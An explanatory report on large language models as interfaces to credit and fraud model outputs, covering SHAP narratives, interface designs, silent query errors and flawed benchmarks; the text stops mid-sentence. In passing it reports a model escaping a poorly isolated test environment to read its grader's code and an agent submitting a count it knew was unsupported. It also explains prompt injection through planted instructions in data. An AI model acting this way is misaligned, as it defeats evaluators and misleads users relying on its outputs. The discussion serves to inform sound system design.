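# Large language models as interfaces to machine-learning outputs: comprehension, speed and security

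## What a language interface to a predictive model is

A language interface is a large language model that sits between a predictive model and the people who use its outputs. A predictive model is a program that has learned from past cases to estimate something about a new one, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a bank account is moving stolen money. It outputs numbers. The large language model, a text-generating system of the kind behind ChatGPT, turns those numbers into sentences and answers questions about them. It usually has no part in the prediction and writes from whatever material the surrounding software provides.

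*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one such system, built to spot money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen funds). For every prediction, a separate calculation produces 280 numbers, one for each input. Software selects the ten largest and gives them to a language model, along with the corresponding inputs' names, their values for that account and the direction in which each pushed the result. The language model writes the explanation. The developers tried three language models and chose one for production.

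### Scores, thresholds and decisions

The output of a predictive model is usually a score between 0 and 1, which people read as a probability. Someone must pick a threshold to turn that score into a decision. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a credit-risk system built on 32,581 public loan records, with a threshold of 0.362, the value that best balanced missed defaults against false alarms in the training data. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) used 0.25 on a different set of loans to get enough refusals to study. A score of 0.40 leads to refusal under either threshold but to approval under a threshold of 0.50. An explanation that covers only the score therefore leaves out part of the reason for the refusal, and that can be the larger part. In Pratama and Tseng's system, the threshold affected the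 lender's costs more than the choice of model did.

A score of 0.70 means that seven in ten borrowers with that score default only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the event happens. Pratama and Tseng's system ranked borrowers well, but its calibration error was 0.117, more than twice the limit of 0.05 they had set.

### The loan case

Take an invented applicant who asks a bank for a loan over 48 months. Her checking account holds less than 200 euros, and she has repaid earlier loans on time. The bank's predictive model puts her risk of default at 0.70. The bank refuses anyone at 0.50 or above, so it refuses her. This is the raw output:

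| Item | Her value | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all applicants | | 0.45 |
| Loan duration | 48 months | +0.15 |
| Checking account | under 200 euros | +0.10 |
| Credit history | earlier loans repaid | −0.04 |
| All other inputs together | | +0.04 |
| **Predicted risk** | | **0.70** |
| Threshold | | 0.50 (refuse) |

The signed numbers form a feature attribution, a list of how much each input raised or lowered one prediction. The most common method for producing one is SHAP, whose numbers are called SHAP values. Each value is an input's effect on the prediction, averaged over all combinations of the other inputs.

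A simplified model with only two inputs, duration and the checking account, shows where the 0.15 comes from. With neither input known, the model's output is the average, 0.45. The output is 0.57 with duration alone, 0.52 with the account alone, and 0.70 with both. Duration therefore adds 0.12 if it comes first and 0.18 if it comes second, for a mean of 0.15. The account adds 0.07 or 0.13, for a mean of 0.10. With *n* inputs, there are *n*! orders in which to add them, and an input's SHAP value is the mean of what it adds over all of them. Software uses shortcuts to avoid that many runs, and fills in "unknown" inputs with values from other people's records. The contributions always add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average.

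The averaging is needed because inputs interact. In the two-input version, duration and the account add 0.12 and 0.07 on their own but 0.25 together, and SHAP splits the extra 0.06 equally between them. This seems to agree with common sense, at least in simple cases. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), 34 people without special training saw a small model that used fever and cough to predict a disease, and divided the credit between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split.

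A SHAP value describes the model and does not show that long loans cause default. It also does not predict how changing an input would change the score. Subtracting 0.15 from 0.70 does not give the applicant's score with a shorter loan; the bank has to rerun the model to find that. If it reruns the model with 24 months and gets 0.48, then "24 months instead of 48" is a counterfactual, a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. People who compute counterfactuals usually look for the smallest such change, or one that the applicant could realistically make.

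### Why people struggle with the numbers

Most people who receive a credit decision have never seen an attribution. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that a loan applicant has no way to tell what a SHAP value such as +0.135 means or how it compares with the next one. The sign adds to the confusion, because in the loan case a positive value is bad for the applicant. Each value is also measured from an average that the applicant has never heard of.

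Charts that explain a model's predictions can be hard to understand. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants who used SHAP plots found them very confusing, and one complained of "too many bars and numbers". The plots also showed long bars when every contribution was small, so a reader who ignored the scale could mistake trivial inputs for important ones. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment with German loan data in which non-experts found SHAP difficult, mainly because of the probabilities, but informative once they understood it. Experts in related fields can also struggle with the plots. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations should offer under EU data-protection law, one expert participant called the SHAP plot "too difficult for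 me" and another preferred written text to plots.

### From numbers to a narrative

That preference is the case for a narrative, the prose that a language model writes from a prediction and its attributions. A good one for the loan case might run:

> The model estimates a 70% risk that this loan will not be repaid. The average for all applicants is 45%, and the bank refuses applications at 50% or above. The loan's length, 48 months, raised the estimate most. Your low checking account balance, under 200 euros, raised it less. Your record of repaying earlier loans lowered it slightly. The other details of your application together raised it slightly.

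Anyone can check each sentence against a row of the table. The text contains no advice because it draws only on the table, which has no counterfactuals.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that a prose explanation should be a narrative, meaning connected text with causes and effects. A mere description lists one input after another ("with a SHAP contribution of +0.13") and leaves the reader to work out how they fit together. But connections are easy to invent. In the paper's own sample narrative, the model first looks at the loan amount and then weighs other facts against it, although SHAP values contain no such sequence.

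The same thing happens in a real narrative that Van den Bulck and colleagues published. It concerns an applicant in a German loan dataset from the 1970s whose situation resembles the loan case, with a 48-month loan and a 70% risk against a threshold of 25%. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the values, directions and order of importance right, and the researchers scored the text as fully faithful. The language model also explained that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion" and advised a loan closer to 18 months. The explanation comes from its general knowledge about money. The advice draws on the average loan among approved applicants, which was in its instructions, but it was not given a rerun of the predictive model at 18 months. Both remarks may well be right, but neither comes from the attributions, and a reader cannot tell them apart from the sentences that do.

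### What the language model does with its input

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a likely next one, adds it to the end and repeats. In a chat, software converts the messages into a single sequence of tokens, often with special markers to show who wrote each message, and the model continues that sequence in the same way (Hugging Face, *Transformers documentation*).

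In the loan case, that sequence might contain the bank's instructions ("write for a lay reader, do not make up reasons"), the table above, whatever the applicant typed into the "purpose of loan" box, and her question. The bank's developers think of these as separate, but the language model receives them as one stream of text. David C contrasts this with a database in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A properly written database query keeps commands and data apart, so the database engine can never treat what a customer types as a command. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation between instructions and data.

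Language models can mistake a user's own words for part of a pasted text, even when the text is harmless. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 language models 300 editing jobs in which a user pastes some text, then adds a casual remark on the next line. All 20 sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. An extra blank line did not significantly reduce the error rate in any model, but explicit markers around the pasted text did in 19. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 19% to 2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 32% to 11.7%. When the researchers also told the models to leave out anything beyond the markers, ten of the 20, including these two, stopped making the mistake altogether. Developers can therefore make the boundaries much clearer, but the markers are a convention that the model has learned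 to follow, and it can fail to follow them. Attackers exploit that weakness by planting instructions in the data, a technique known as prompt injection.

*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) stresses that a language model can only produce text. It needs a tool call to look something up. In the process described in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the developer's software sends the question with a list of available tools, and the language model returns the name of a tool and the values to use. The software runs the tool and sends back the result, and the language model writes its answer or requests another tool call. If a loan officer asks whether 24 months would have made a difference, the language model can request a rerun of the predictive model with that duration, receive 0.48 and report it. A database query works the same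 way. The language model writes a request for records in a formal language, usually SQL, and the software runs it with whatever access rights the bank has granted.

The descriptions of the tools and the results they return join the same stream of text as everything else the language model processes. By default, the language model determines whether to call a tool, although developers can force a call. If it doesn't call one, its figure for a 24-month loan is a guess that looks just like a computed answer.

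### Readable, faithful, understood, useful

People who praise a language interface may mean that its text is easy to read, that the text is faithful to the attributions, or that it helps readers understand the predictive model or make better decisions. In practice, an interface can do some of these things without doing the others.

Readability is the easiest quality to achieve and the least informative. Pratama and Tseng asked a small language model, Microsoft's Phi-2, to explain why their system gave one borrower a 94% chance of default. The explanation was fluent and stated the risk level correctly, but it got the direction of three of its four factors wrong. It said the borrower's age, income and plan to fund a venture had raised the predicted risk, when they had lowered it. It also left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. This is a single case from a weak model, so it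 doesn't show how often such errors occur. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often models gave the correct direction for the three most important inputs in each case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 98.6% of the time and GPT-4o mini 71.2%.

A narrative is faithful if it agrees with the attributions the language model was given, but those attributions may be a poor guide to the predictive model. Pratama and Tseng call an attribution "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". When they ran a second attribution method, LIME, on their system, the input it ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. A narrative could be perfectly faithful to either ranking.

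A text that is faithful to the model can also mislead. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested 200 people on faithful explanations, asking about both what each one stated and what it left open. When people found the stated part easy, they were more inclined to read in things the explanation did not contain. A reader of the loan narrative might conclude, without support from the text, that the bank turns down all 48-month loans or that a fuller checking account would have been enough. Such misunderstanding is hard to measure because there is no standard test of how well end users understand an explanation, as *ContextualSHAP* (2025) notes. Many studies ask people to rate their own understanding, which is different from testing it.

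Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people, most of them new to lending, each judge eight loan applications with different kinds of help. Feature attributions did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants rated counterfactuals harder to understand, yet a later analysis linked them to better decisions. That result deserves some caution because the analysis was unplanned and the benefit seemed to shrink when the AI's advice was correct. Still, it is a reason not to choose an explanation by asking people which one they found clearest.

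### Who uses the interface, and what for

Which of these qualities matters most depends on who is asking. The loan applicant, as the affected person, wants to know the main reasons in her own terms, whether any of the facts are wrong, and what she could change. To learn what she could change, she needs a counterfactual, and an attribution is a poor substitute. In many places the law also gives her a right to an explanation, which she may be able to use without following all of it. Experts in *The explanation dialogues* thought that customers could contest a decision they did not understand, because the explanation showed them where to inquire further.

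The front-line decision-maker, here the loan officer, has perhaps a few minutes to review a file and decide whether to overrule the score. The officer needs to know how far the score is from the threshold, roughly how reliable the model is for similar applicants, and whether the file contains anything the model could not have known about. A fluent explanation of why the model is right doesn't help with that decision and could easily make it harder.

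An analyst asks questions about many cases at once, such as how many refusals last month involved low balances or which inputs drive the model overall. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) calls an explanation of the model's general behaviour global and an explanation of one prediction local. Answering global questions usually requires database queries. The analyst needs to see the query as well as the answer, because a count of refusals that left out one branch would look as plausible as the correct one.

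The auditor, who may work for the bank or its regulator, wants to know whether the reason the bank gave was the actual basis for the model's prediction. Because the auditor is checking the narrative, it cannot serve as evidence. The auditor needs the stored prediction, the attributions, the instructions given to the language model and the exact text sent to the applicant. Van den Bulck and colleagues told their language models to leave the SHAP values out of the narrative, which suits a letter to an applicant but not an auditor, who would ask for those values first.

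## Choosing how the language model reaches the outputs

Developers can connect a language model to a predictive model's outputs in four main ways. As a narrator, the language model turns a finished table into prose. As a translator, it maps the user's question to operations from a fixed set, which ordinary software then runs. As a query writer, it writes its own database queries and sometimes other code. The fourth design replaces the separate predictive model with one small language model trained to give both the prediction and the explanation.

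How the language model reaches the outputs determines what people can ask, where errors arise and whether anyone is likely to notice them. The loan applicant's question, "Why was this loan refused, and what would change that?", is a good test because its two halves require different material. Answering the first half requires her score (0.70), the bank's threshold (0.50) and the attributions. Answering the second requires a counterfactual, which means rerunning the predictive model, as in the run that gave 0.48 for a 24-month loan.

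### Narrators

In a narrator, the language model only writes the text, and other software does the rest. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) applies this design to detecting faults in power systems and predicting buildings' energy use. The software runs SHAP and LIME, then collects the prediction, the most important inputs and the direction of each input's effect into a structured summary. It inserts the summary into a fixed prompt, and the language model writes five points about it.

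For the applicant, the software would fetch the table of her score and attributions, and the language model would use it to explain the refusal. But the table has no counterfactual, so the language model should respond that it cannot work out what would change the decision. It might instead subtract the loan length's 0.15, get 0.55, and tell her that the bank would refuse a shorter loan too. She would then give up on a loan she could have had. Developers can prevent this by computing a few counterfactuals for every applicant in advance and adding them to the table, but these only cover the questions they foresee. If she asks about 36 months and the table only has 24, the language model would again be guessing.

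A narrator only puts the results it receives into words, so it cannot run the wrong calculation. Errors come from either its wording or the numbers it receives. A reader can catch a wording error by comparing the text with the table, provided the interface shows both. Problems with the numbers may not be visible in the table. Nanduri and colleagues report that the SHAP values for their building-energy model were highly sensitive to small changes in the input, which neither a narrator nor a reader could detect from a single table.

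The prompt can also cause problems by requiring information that the language model wasn't given. Nanduri and colleagues ask for five points, the last of which covers potential issues such as biases. The summary they give the model contains little evidence of bias, so it has to rely on general knowledge.

### Translators

A translator lets people ask their own questions but leaves the calculations to ordinary code. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) introduced this design in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. In their system, the language model turns each question into an expression in a small formal language with about two dozen operations. These include selecting records, changing an input, running the predictive model, returning attributions, searching for counterfactuals and looking for patterns in the model's mistakes.

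For the applicant's question, the expression would select her record and request its attributions and counterfactuals. Code runs all three operations and puts the results into a reply. Operations can also be combined, so a doctor using a diabetes model can ask what would happen to the predictions for men over twenty if their glucose fell by ten. Users do not have to pick an explanation method, because the software runs several, measures how closely each matches the predictive model and uses the most accurate.

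An unconstrained language model might write an expression that the software cannot run. At each step of generation, TalkToModel prevents this by setting the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero. The expression is therefore always valid, though it may be the wrong one.

To measure accuracy, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets, paired each question with the correct expression, and paid crowd workers to reword the questions. After removing poor rewordings, they tested several language models. The best was T5 Large, which they had fine-tuned (trained further) on artificial examples. The table shows how often its expressions exactly matched the correct ones.

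| Dataset | Questions | Familiar combinations of operations | New combinations | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 200 | 74.6% | 44.6% | 63.5% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 146 | 76.9% | 24.1% | 66.4% |
| Diabetes | 190 | 84.4% | 51.2% | 76.8% |

Exact matching is strict, since a differently written expression could give the same answer. The drop for new combinations still matters, because real questions often join two requests, as the applicant's does. Most participants in a user study found TalkToModel easier to use than a dashboard, but a system that misreads a third of questions about credit is hard to offer to customers.

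*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the special grammar with function calling, the usual way language models call tools. The system explains forecasts of an office building's electricity use and gives the language model 20 functions, including SHAP attributions, reruns with changed inputs and a search for counterfactuals. The developers adapted it to a heart-disease model by rewriting the function descriptions, with no new training.

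One of their test questions is close to the applicant's. A user who has just looked at record 38 asks, "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The correct response is two function calls, one for the prediction and one for counterfactuals, both with record number 38. The user doesn't repeat the number, so the language model has to take it from the earlier conversation.

The best of four language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose exactly the right calls for 94% and 93% of questions on two overlapping sets of 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88% and 91%, GPT-5-mini 74% and 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B 78% and 74%. All four are older and cheaper than the best models of late 2026, so a new system could well do better. Krjutškov and colleagues compare their 94% with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the two systems answered different questions using different operations, and 76.8% was the best of TalkToModel's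 three results. Language models also wrote 80 of the questions in each set, which the researchers then checked and corrected, and real users' questions may be messier. With only 100 questions, the 94% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Comparing the four models with each other is more useful, since they had the same functions and questions, and the worst made about four times as many mistakes as the best.

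A translator's errors come mostly from misreading the question, and a well-designed interface can make the misreading visible. TalkToModel's published replies begin by restating the group they cover, such as "On data with age greater than 30.0", so a user who meant to include 30-year-olds can see the mistake. The Explainability Assistant requires the language model to describe its planned actions in plain words, and it also lists the functions about to run. The list is better evidence because the description is more generated text, which could state the right plan next to the wrong function call. A loan officer could learn to read such a list, but an applicant probably needs the restated question.

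The fixed set of operations is also the design's main limit. If an applicant asks whether another branch would have approved her and no operation covers that question, the system should tell her it cannot answer. But a language model that must always return a valid operation may return the nearest one instead.

### Query writers and data agents

A language model that writes database queries can answer questions for which nobody has prepared a function. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) applies this approach to an image classifier. It stores explanations of the classifier's individual predictions in a database, as rules about which objects mattered in each image. A user can ask, "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?" One language model writes the query in SQL, software checks and runs it, and a second language model puts the result into a sentence. The interface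 also shows some of the images behind the answer.

GLARE gives its language model less freedom than most query-writing systems do. Vasu and Mangannavar fine-tuned the model on 50,000 artificial questions generated from 24 query templates. On 500 new questions from the same templates, the main version, Gemma 2 9B, returned the correct result 95.2% of the time. Hand-written pattern rules reached 74.4%, and the same model without fine-tuning got almost nothing right.

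A bank could store its scores, thresholds and attributions in the same way. A query for the applicant's record would explain her refusal, and an analyst could use the same interface to find which input most often led to refusals last month. The second half of her question is harder to answer because the database holds only decisions on actual applications, and she did not apply for a 24-month term. A query writer might offer the average length of approved loans as an answer. That number would be correct, but it describes other borrowers and does not show what the model would do with her application.

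To answer properly, the system has to run the predictive model. A data agent is a language interface that can do this. It writes and runs its own queries or code over several steps, using each result to decide on the next. It could retrieve her record, load the model, try 36 months, then 24, and report the 0.48. But it could also use an older version of her application, an outdated model or last year's threshold, and any of these would produce an answer that looks normal.

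A data agent has the most freedom of any of these designs, so the bank has to contain it. While Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) were developing *Argo-Bench*, a test for data agents, one model escaped from a poorly isolated test environment and read the code that graded it. Attackers can also plant instructions in the records an agent reads.

### The silent error

If a query names a column that does not exist, the database rejects it and the user sees an error. *TAHOE* (2026) distinguishes such syntax errors from semantic errors, in which the query runs but returns the wrong data. The user gets no warning of a semantic error, and detecting one requires a known correct answer or a person who checks the query.

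Suppose the bank received 1,000 applications last month and refused 400. Of the 200 applications for loans longer than 36 months, it refused 120. An analyst asks how often the bank refuses long loans. The answer is 120 out of 200, or 60%. A query that divides the 120 by all 400 refusals returns 30%, which is the share of refusals that involved long loans. Both queries run without error and return plausible results. If the language model uses the second result, it writes "The bank refused 30% of long loans last month", and the analyst can't tell from that sentence which division the query performed.

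Blank entries cause subtler errors. To find customers who have never defaulted, a query can look for those whose number is not in the table of defaults. One common way of writing this in SQL returns nobody if that table contains a single blank customer number. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) built such cases into *ESQ-Bench*, a test on company-style databases. They point out that a faulty query can return the right rows on test data and the wrong ones later, when the data contains a blank.

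GLARE shows how common silent errors can be when questions are unfamiliar. On 300 questions that had unfamiliar wording or needed unfamiliar kinds of query, 99.3% of its queries ran but only 35.0% returned the correct result. For nearly two thirds of the questions, the user would have received a wrong answer with no error message. Accuracy fell to 12% on questions with informal wording such as "yo how many", and all seven questions with double negatives failed. When a question needed a kind of query that the language model had not learned, the model tended to produce the closest template it knew. Vasu and Mangannavar describe this as graceful degradation, but for someone relying on the answer it is arguably worse than a crash, because a crash shows that the answer is missing.

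Showing the query helps only people who can read SQL. A loan officer probably won't spot the wrong denominator, though an analyst may. Some questions also have more than one reasonable reading, so the system would have to ask which one the user means. Language models have been poor at this. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a test called BIRD-Interact that combines ambiguous questions with follow-ups. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the test's tasks in conversation and 17.00% when it could act as an agent. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and the tasks test more than the ability to clarify a question.

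### Accuracy on company databases

Systems that write database queries now score high on the best-known tests, but those scores may overstate how well they would do on a private database, such as a bank's. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions about databases on the cloud platform Snowflake. The best system answered 23.8% correctly when the test came out, and Tomitsuka and colleagues report a best score of 96.7% by September 2026. On BIRD, the leading system reached 82.4%, against 93.0% for humans. Many of the databases in Spider 2.0-Snow are public ones that tutorials and textbooks describe in detail, while a particular bank's tables appear in no tutorial.

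Results are far worse on BEAVER, which uses real, private company databases. Agents running GPT-5.2 reached 10.8% accuracy, according to *NIFT-SQL* (2026). Hints about which tables and columns to use roughly doubled accuracy, so finding the right data is a large part of the difficulty, but most answers were still wrong. GPT-5.2 is several versions old, and Tomitsuka and colleagues mention faults in an early release of BEAVER, so the exact figure may not hold for a current model.

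Mishra and colleagues measured the effect of database size more directly by testing language models on databases of about 10, 50 and 170 tables. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.4%, 74.9% and 68.7%. These percentages exclude queries that failed to run, so the share of all questions answered correctly may be lower. The largest database, with 177 tables, imitates a bank's core system and has column names like ACCT_BAL_AMT_USD. To reflect a history of software replacements, it lists customers under four headings: customer, party, client and counterparty. A query that uses the wrong heading can still return a plausible number.

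*Argo-Bench* has the most recent models and the hardest tasks. It simulates a New York food-delivery company whose data fill 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. Because the company is simulated, the graders know the true answers, including which accounts are fraudulent. An agent has to do an analyst's whole job, which includes forecasting costs, publishing figures for a dashboard and banning accounts. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks at an average cost of $4.71 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 24.8% at $0.49 per task.

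An agent would handle simpler questions about stored outputs better than those numbers suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 90.0 points out of 100 on finance tasks and 84.6 on dashboards, but 35.3 on forecasts. However, the simulated database is tidier than a real one. It has no outdated tables that contradict current ones, and the consultants who helped design it named this as the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Tomitsuka and colleagues present the test as a way to compare agents and warn against using it to estimate how an agent would perform at a real company.

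Most of the failures are silent errors on a larger scale. In one task, agents had to work out which customers were members when the company sent them an offer. Many used the membership contract dates, but a customer whose card is declined loses the benefits weeks before the contract ends. Seven of these runs got every other figure right to within a few dollars. GPT-6.1 Sol started with the same assumption, checked it against actual orders, found 1,057 orders from supposed members that had received no benefit, and started again. It was one of only three models to publish the right table.

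Checking against a second source seems to work better than asking several times. Dave and colleagues describe a popular safeguard in which a system generates several queries and trusts the result if they agree. They recommend it when accuracy matters more than speed, since a language model's stated confidence is often unreliable. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *SALUS*. If four language models are each right 65% of the time and err independently, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.35⁴, or about 1.5%.

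However, their errors are often not independent. In another Argo-Bench task, agents had to count how many location reports the couriers' app had sent. The app reports every half hour when a courier is idle, but the database keeps only the hourly reports. In 46 of 47 completed runs, agents got every monthly count wrong because of this, so agreement between models would have made a wrong answer look more reliable. GPT-6 Astra identified the gap and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but still submitted the count.

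### Faults in the tests

The usual way to score a query is to run it and compare its result with that of a reference query written by a person. Many of those reference queries are wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 52.8% of the questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries. SQL experts found these faults with help from a language model. One reference query swaps longitude and latitude, and another counts kindergarten pupils although the question is about grades 1 to 12.

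These are silent errors made by people, and they distort the rankings. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, while others fell. The errors can therefore penalise correct queries as well as inflate scores.

Estimates of the error rate vary with what auditors count as a fault. Jin and colleagues include ambiguous questions, which raises their figures. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) counts these separately and finds definite bugs in 27 of 106 reference queries for BIRD's financial database, including one that returns the youngest person when the question is about the oldest. Zhou and colleagues checked 200 BIRD questions by hand, found faults in 68, and estimate a rate of 37% for the whole development set. They calculate that, at that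 rate, nobody can reliably tell the top-ranked system from the next 20.

Corrections have helped only partly. BIRD's maintainers released a revised version in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 faults that Zhou and colleagues found. Spider 2.0's maintainers have updated their reference queries since the version that Jin and colleagues audited, so its current error rate may be lower. A harder problem is that, according to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), many Spider 2.0 questions have several valid queries with different correct results, and the maintainers keep having to update the scoring.

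A buyer therefore cannot rely on a leaderboard for an error rate. Testing on the organisation's own questions would be more informative, provided that two people work out each correct answer independently. The test should include casually worded questions and questions that the data cannot answer, because vendors' demonstrations are likely to leave both out.

### Models that predict and explain

The other three designs keep the predictive model separate from the language model. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) trained a small language model to replace it. They began with a conventional model that estimates how much advanced mathematics courses would raise a US student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college. Software split each estimate into an average, contributions from the student's characteristics and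 a remainder it could not attribute. A larger language model wrote these up as narratives, and the researchers fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma 4 on about 7,300 of them. The resulting model takes a student's details and writes an estimate, the reasons for it and a recommendation.

The main attraction is privacy. The model runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection, so a school never has to send student records to an outside company. Each answer takes about ten seconds. A bank could train a similar model on its credit model. It would take an applicant's details as text and return a risk, the reasons and a decision, such as a refusal. To see whether a 24-month loan would change the decision, a loan officer could enter the same details with that loan term and compare the two answers.

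The language model generates every number in those answers as text. In the other designs, someone can check the prose against a separately computed score, but here the explanation can agree with the estimate beside it when both are wrong. On 1,834 held-out students, 98.8% of the narratives passed a check for consistency with the model's own stated figures. Yet the small language model recommended the course to all 34 students for whom the original model had recommended against it. Its decisions still matched the original's 98.1% of the time, the same rate that a system would achieve by always recommending the course.

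The small model also pulled its estimates towards the average. On the test data, a one-point difference between two students in the original estimates shrank to about 0.55 of a point. If a bank's small model compressed scores around the average of 0.45 by the same factor, an applicant at 0.53 would score about 0.49 and be approved instead of refused.

Some of these errors begin in the original model. Pan and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true effect of a treatment on each person. When harm was rare and the original model was realistic, the original model recommended treatment to 92.6% of the people whom treatment would harm, and the small language model recommended it to all of them. Even when the researchers trained the small model on perfect estimates, it recommended treatment to 28.9% of those people. In every condition, more than 99% of the small model's narratives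 passed the check. This makes the design a poor choice for rare but important cases such as money mules, because a small model could miss every one and still match the original's output almost all the time.

### Matching the design to the user

A translator is usually the best starting point for questions about individual decisions. It can rerun the predictive model, it uses tested code for the arithmetic, and its interface can show what it is about to do. It is also the easiest of the four designs to extend safely, since developers can log the questions it fails to answer and add functions for the common ones. A narrator is enough for a standard letter with precomputed counterfactuals. Query writers suit analysts who can check SQL, and an organisation can turn the queries those analysts approve into fixed functions for everyone else. Many organisations will need more than one design.

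| Design | Questions it can answer | Freedom of the language model | Where errors enter | What the user can check | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | Those the developers foresaw | Wording only | Attributions, wording | Text against the table | Letters and standard reports |
| Translator | Anything its functions cover, including "what if" | Choice of function and values | Misread question, missing function | Restated question, list of functions | Applicants and loan officers |
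| Query writer | Anything in the database | Writes queries | Wrong table, filter or calculation | The query, for readers of SQL | Analysts |
| Data agent | Almost anything the data and model can support | Writes and runs code over many steps | Every step, including the choice of data and goal | The code and a long log | Specialists who verify results |
| Self-explaining model | Predictions and reasons for one case at a time | Produces the prediction, reasons and advice | Original model, training, generated numbers | Very little without the original model | Offline use where rare cases matter little |

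## Writing the explanation and checking it against the model

Most of these designs end with a language model putting results into words, and the model can misstate correct results. Researchers have studied these errors most closely in narrators. Their method of measuring them is also useful in production, because a bank can run the same check on every letter before sending it.

### What goes into the prompt

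After the predictive model produces a score, software computes the SHAP values, sorts the inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, and puts the top few into a fixed prompt. Van den Bulck and colleagues use three. Their prompt first describes the dataset and briefly explains SHAP values, including which sign means higher risk. It then gives the applicant's details alongside the averages or distributions among accepted applicants, followed by the score and the threshold. It ends with the three inputs, their SHAP values and the writing instructions. In the loan case, the three inputs would be the loan's duration (+0.15), the checking account (+0.10) and the credit history (−0.04).

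The instructions require the predicted risk, the main reasons in order of importance, the direction of each reason's effect, and what the applicant should do next, within 250 words. The prompt contains no counterfactuals to base that advice on, so a bank that wants advice in its letters should add precomputed ones to the prompt.

Developers also choose what to leave out. Inputs outside the top three appear in the applicant's details but without SHAP values, so the language model has no evidence of whether they raised or lowered the prediction. This keeps the text short but loses some information. In Pratama and Tseng's credit-risk system, the top four of 17 inputs accounted for an average of 72.3% of the total size of an applicant's attributions. Developers must also decide whether the language model sees protected attributes such as sex, age and race, even if the predictive model never used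 them.

When small language models make predictions directly, the reasons they give often disagree with computed attributions. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences. They asked each model whether an input had a positive, negative or neutral effect, then compared its answers with SHAP values computed for its own predictions. The answers matched for 25% to 57% of inputs on average, when guessing would give 33%. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, also found frequent mismatches on loan data. The models had at most nine billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But checking their reasons would still require computed attributions, so a bank may as well give the model those attributions from the start instead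 of asking it for reasons.

Detailed instructions make explanations more accurate. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave four language models the same data with either full or minimal instructions. The minimal instructions lowered accuracy on the order of importance by 13 to 19 percentage points and on direction by 6 to 19.

### Turning prose back into data

A program cannot directly compare a sentence with a row of numbers, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use a second language model, the extractor, to read the narrative and fill in a form. The extractor enters the value, direction and importance stated in the narrative for each input. Ordinary code then compares the form with the original table.

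The extractor is not given the correct answers, so it cannot copy them. Van den Bulck and colleagues also chose an extractor from a company whose models had written none of the narratives, because language models tend to favour text from their own family. Their form has to prevent some easy mistakes. For example, if a letter says that the applicant asked for 48 months and that accepted applicants average 18, only the 48 belongs in the form.

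The extractor seems accurate enough to be useful. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues created narratives with known faults by shuffling the SHAP values among the inputs before generating the text. The check flagged all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives that people had written. Seven of those had real errors or ambiguous wording, which leaves one false alarm among 53 correct texts. Van den Bulck and colleagues read 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. Both tests are small, and shuffling usually creates several errors at once, so catching all 60 does not show that the extractor would catch a single subtle error.

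### Scoring a narrative by hand

Value accuracy is the share of stated values that are correct, sign accuracy the share of stated directions, and rank accuracy the share of stated positions in the order of importance. All three use the same formula:

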